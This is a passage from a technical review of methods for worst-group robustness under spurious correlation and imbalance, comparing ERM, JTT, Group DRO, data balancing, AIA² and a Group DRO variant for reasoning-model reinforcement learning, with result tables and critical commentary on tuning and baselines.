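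Yang and colleagues then tested which part of the network benefits from balanced data. Balancing the data for the last layer alone improved on ERM by 8.1% under spurious correlation and 11.9% under class imbalance, but had no effect under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the feature extractor helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1%. They conclude that ERM's features are good enough for some shifts but not for others. The result for spurious correlation agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings from refitting last layers. The 1.1% gain is weak evidence that attribute imbalance needs better features.

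### When worst-group accuracy rises and precision falls

Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, so it indicates how far to trust a given prediction, which worst-group accuracy does not. On the datasets they plot, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision.

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are ill, and two models are each equally accurate for men and women. The accuracies below are close to those on CheXpert before and after retraining, but the patient numbers are invented.

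| | First model: predicts ill | First model: predicts healthy | Second model: predicts ill | Second model: predicts healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 42 | 58 | 75 | 25 |
| 900 healthy patients | 54 | 846 | 189 | 711 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 42% to 75%, because the second model finds many more of the ill patients. But it also raises far more false alarms: only 75 of its 264 positive predictions are right. Precision falls from 44% to 28%, and average accuracy from 88.8% to 78.6%. Whether the second model is better overall depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary examination, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

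The trade-off that Yang and colleagues call fundamental isn't mathematically necessary. A model that found 75 of the ill patients and still cleared 846 of the healthy ones would have a precision of 58% and beat the first model on both measures. The second model seems to differ from the first only in having a lower threshold for predicting illness. If many of the robust methods mostly lower the threshold, their scores would show the negative correlation that Yang and colleagues observed.

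On CheXpert, Gourabathina and colleagues found that refitting the last layer with balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.3%. JTT did worse than refitting on both measures, with a worst-group accuracy of 60.4% and an average of 75.2%. Their worst-group figures for these methods match those of Yang and colleagues to one decimal place, so we shouldn't count the two papers as independent confirmation.

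### Balancing as a baseline

If much of the gain comes from correcting imbalance, a method that searches for groups should at least beat plain balancing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared ERM, JTT and Group DRO with four kinds of balancing. They balanced either classes or groups, and did so either by sampling examples from the smaller ones more often or by discarding examples from the larger ones until all were the same size. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, trained each five times, and chose the final models using group-labelled validation data.

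| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Classes balanced by sampling | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Groups balanced by sampling | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
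| Groups balanced by discarding | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Balancing the classes by sampling scores 2.1 points higher than JTT on average. Most of that lead comes from CelebA, where JTT's score varied by 7.7 points between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that JTT showed no advantage over class balancing. JTT also took 74 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for class balancing.

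Class balancing helps for different reasons on different datasets. On CivilComments, where ERM mostly misses the rarer label, it corrects that error directly. On CelebA, it raises the share of men in the training data who are blond from 2% to about 11%, which makes gender weaker evidence of hair colour. On Waterbirds, the background matches 95% of the birds in both classes, so balancing doesn't change how often it matches, and worst-group accuracy rises by only 0.6 points.

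Discarding examples is risky when the groups are unknown. Balancing the Waterbirds classes this way keeps 30% of the landbirds, including about 56 of the 184 pictured on water. But discarding works very well when the groups are known. A network trained on 56 Waterbirds images from each group, or 224 in all, reached 89.1%, the highest Waterbirds score in the comparison. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether such benchmarks are too easy, or whether the reweighting methods fail to use the other 4,571 images. The network starts from pretrained weights, so it doesn't have to learn what a bird looks like from the 224 images.

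Discarding examples also avoids the problem that Zhai and colleagues proved for reweighting, because removing an example changes the solution that training reaches. In the earlier case with two training examples, dropping the second moves the solution from $(1,-1,0)$ to $(1,0,0)$. Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues fit this account. When they considered only weakly regularised models trained without early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for groups balanced by sampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for groups balanced by discarding.

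MultiNLI is the exception, with Group DRO 8.4 points ahead of every kind of balancing. Discarding data to make the groups equal would leave 1,521 pairs in each, or 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. That is too much data to lose to remove a cue that appears in so few pairs. Group DRO adds weight to a group only while its loss is high, so it can correct a mild correlation without discarding most of the data.

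Class balancing can also lower worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, without using group labels. Resampling the classes gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.6%, although that figure varied by 18 points between runs. ERM and JTT both reached 72.1%, AFR reached 74.2%, and their own method, MARLA, reached 78.2%.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

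Idrissi and colleagues report an ERM score of 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues and 72.6% for Liu and colleagues. All three teams fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the same images. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely over learning rates, penalties and batch sizes and trained for up to 360 passes through the data. Their best ERM model used batches of four images and stopped after about 257 passes. Tuning can therefore account for a difference of 25 points without any robust method.

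The next table shows how this affects the apparent gain from one method. Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels, while Yang and colleagues and Paranjape and colleagues did not. The figures from Paranjape and colleagues are for waterbirds on land and blond men, and their network is BEiT, a newer image encoder.

| Comparison by | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, JTT | Difference | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, JTT | Difference |
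|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | +14.1 | 47.2% | 81.1% | +33.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | +0.1 | 79.7% | 75.6% | −4.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 71.2% | +2.1 | 57.6% | 48.3% | −9.3 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 90.2% | 83.5% | −6.7 | 39.6% | 75.8% | +36.2 |

Liu et al. and Idrissi et al. report nearly the same Waterbirds score for JTT, but its gain over ERM disappears in Idrissi et al. because their ERM baseline is 13 points higher. On CelebA, estimates of JTT's effect range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 36.

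A new method that reaches 88% on Waterbirds is 28 points better than an ERM baseline of 60.0% but about 2 points worse than one of 90.2%. Even comparisons within one paper depend on how well the baselines were tuned. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same number of trials, which is fairer than comparing a new method with published numbers, but the search then covers each setting less thoroughly for methods with more settings to tune, such as JTT.

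### A recent comparison on text

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, compare several robust methods on five text datasets that rarely appear in this literature. They do so to test their own method, AIA², which leaves the training objective alone and adds new examples where a discovered group lacks them. After some ordinary training, each round works as follows:

1. Represent every training text by a sentence embedding joined to the model's predictions for it.
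2. Link similar texts in a network and divide the network into clusters.
3. Compare the mix of labels in each cluster with the mix in the whole dataset.
4. For labels that a cluster lacks, pick the existing examples with the highest loss and have a large language model rewrite them.
5. Keep the rewrites that the classifier treats like the original but whose wording differs from it, and add them to the training set.

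Suppose 20% of all disaster tweets ask for help, but only 5% of those in one cluster do. The cluster has a deficit of 15 percentage points for that label, so the method adds rewritten requests for help there. Unlike JTT, it upweights a high-loss example only if the example's label is scarce in its cluster. A mislabelled text can still meet this condition, and the language model would then produce more texts with the same wrong label.

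The evaluation groups are known subsets, such as tweets about one disaster or reviews of one company. They are not combinations of a label and a misleading cue, so the evaluation tests robustness to imbalance more than to spurious correlation. The first three rows below give the lowest accuracy in any group. The task in RE3D and CrossNER is to mark names in a text, and their rows give the lowest F1 score, which combines precision with the share of names found.

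| Dataset | Group DRO | JTT | GEORGE | Prototype ensembles | AIA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID (disaster tweets) | 71.5 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| WWW2015 (business reviews) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 54.9 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| RE3D (security documents) | 60.0 | 57.8 | – | 60.1 | 60.5 |
| CrossNER (five subject areas) | 61.9 | 62.5 | – | 61.9 | 63.8 |

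AIA² beats the best alternative on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The comparison has no plain ERM row, so we can't tell from it how much any of the methods gains over standard training. Group DRO with known groups is not an upper bound on this kind of data, since GEORGE beats it on two of the three classification datasets.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the clusters matter by replacing them with the same number of random clusters, which lowered the lowest group score by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Across 39 combinations of group and label in the business reviews, accuracy tended to rise more where the new texts had reduced a deficit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism on one dataset. The method requires eight rounds of training and a language model with 32 billion parameters to write the new texts, although the classifier it improves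 is far smaller.

### What stronger encoders leave to gain

Rao and colleagues' default classifier uses DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language encoder. When they replaced it with ModernBERT, a newer encoder, AIA² lost its lead on the classification datasets. It tied with the best alternative on two of them and fell 0.7 points behind JTT on the disaster tweets. On RE3D, which has only 634 training examples, the lowest F1 score fell from 60.5 to 43.6 for AIA² and from 60.0 to 27.0 for Group DRO. The choice of encoder made a much larger difference on that dataset than the choice of robust method.

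Yang and colleagues found that, for images, worst-group performance rose consistently as they pretrained on more data, going from the usual ImageNet collection to a larger version of it and then to a still larger collection. The design of the network had a less clear effect, and results were mixed when they compared ResNets with vision transformers. On text, the basic BERT model was competitive with several alternatives.

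A better encoder can remove most of the problem of spurious correlations on one dataset and almost none of it on another. When Paranjape and colleagues used BEiT, Group DRO with known groups gained only 7.5 points over ERM on waterbirds on land, but 47.2 on blond men. With a version of DeBERTa for text, it gained 8.4 points on MultiNLI's negation group and 13.4 on toxic comments that mention Black people.

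The two failures may have different causes, which would explain the contrast between birds and hair. Recognising a bird against an unusual background takes good visual features, and broad pretraining supplies them. Blond hair is easy to see, and the last-layer refit by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50's features already contain what the classifier needs. If the problem is how the last layer weighs those features, better features probably won't help much. Careful tuning helped considerably more. ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 79.7% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to choose the model.

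New methods often still start from old encoders. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, as does MARLA (2026). This keeps new results roughly comparable with old ones, but many published gains on Waterbirds therefore address a weakness that a stronger encoder has largely removed.

### Inferring groups with a vision-language model

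Vision-language models such as CLIP, which Domino uses to embed photographs, are another source of groups. Because CLIP gives a picture and its description similar embeddings, it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class. In prompt tuning, a practitioner replaces the ordinary words of the phrase with a few vectors and trains only those, which takes much less computation than training the whole network.

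*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adds inferred groups to this procedure. It first compares each training image with text descriptions of the spurious attribute. If a photograph of a waterbird is closer to a description of a forest than to one of a lake, the method puts it in the group of waterbirds on land. It then tunes the prompt, giving more weight to groups that the model misclassifies.

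Errors therefore determine how much weight each group gets, but the groups themselves come from the descriptions, which have to include the right attribute. The approach is close to Concept DRO, except that it uses phrases instead of generated pictures, and it has the same limitation. By contrast, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* infers its groups with a deliberately biased reference model.

### Difficulty groups in the training of language models

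*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies Group DRO to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. The method groups the problems automatically by how often the model currently solves them, and regroups them as the model improves.

The baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means several answers to the same problem. The model writes four answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right, it scores about 1.73 and each wrong one scores about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

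This makes reweighting work differently than it does in classification, where the worst mistakes change the model's parameters the most. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the problem adds nothing to the model's update, whatever its weight. This may happen with the hardest problems.

To form the groups, the method checks whether at least one of eight answers to a problem is right, averages the result over recent checks, and sorts the problems into bins by that average. A problem changes bins only when its average crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth. The first version of the method, Prompt-GDRO, then updates a running score $S_b$ for each bin and multiplies the training signal by a weight $\omega_b$:

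$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = \exp(\eta\, S_b)$$

Here $\bar\ell_b$ is the bin's average loss in the current batch, $\beta$ sets how quickly the score changes, and $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The method also caps the scores and the weights.

The original Group DRO algorithm sums each group's past losses, so in the earlier example the ratio between the two largest weights reached 2.7 after ten updates. Prompt-GDRO uses a running average instead, which keeps the ratio at 1.1 with the same steady losses. This suits groups whose members keep changing, because old losses soon stop affecting the weights.

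It's less clear that the loss measures difficulty. The scores of the answers to one problem always add up to zero, so before the model is updated on those answers, the average loss as defined is zero for every problem, apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If this definition is taken literally, the weights respond mostly to the penalty and to changes during the update, not to how often the model fails.

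Panaganti and colleagues report that the weight shifted to bins 6 to 8, which they define as problems for which at least one of eight answers was right in 60% to 90% of recent checks. In one figure caption, however, they describe bin 0 as solved problems, which would reverse the scale. Either way, the hardest bin did not get the most weight, so the method behaves more like a curriculum of moderately hard problems than like training on the worst group.

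The second version, Rollout-GDRO, varies how many answers the model writes for each problem while keeping the average at four. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, writing eight answers instead of four raises the chance that at least one is right from 34% to 57%. Panaganti and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of the noise in training, the best number of answers per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best split is two answers and six, which reduces the noise by 20% compared with four each.

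They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 14,100 maths problems. The table gives the share of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points, and the paper's headline figures of about 10% are relative gains. Every result comes from the best checkpoint of its run, with no measure of variation between runs, so some of the gain may be luck. Gains in average accuracy tend to be smallest on the hardest problems. On two years of AIME, a competition for strong school students, Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points at each model size, or roughly one problem in 60.

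These figures are averages over all the test problems. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only for a smaller study of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of Group DRO that used given problem classes, and 39.6% with their own weights. Their method kept about 24 groups active during training, but there were only about ten difficulty bins. The study therefore seems to have used a different grouping from the main experiments, and its gain may come more from the smoother weights than from groups inferred from difficulty.
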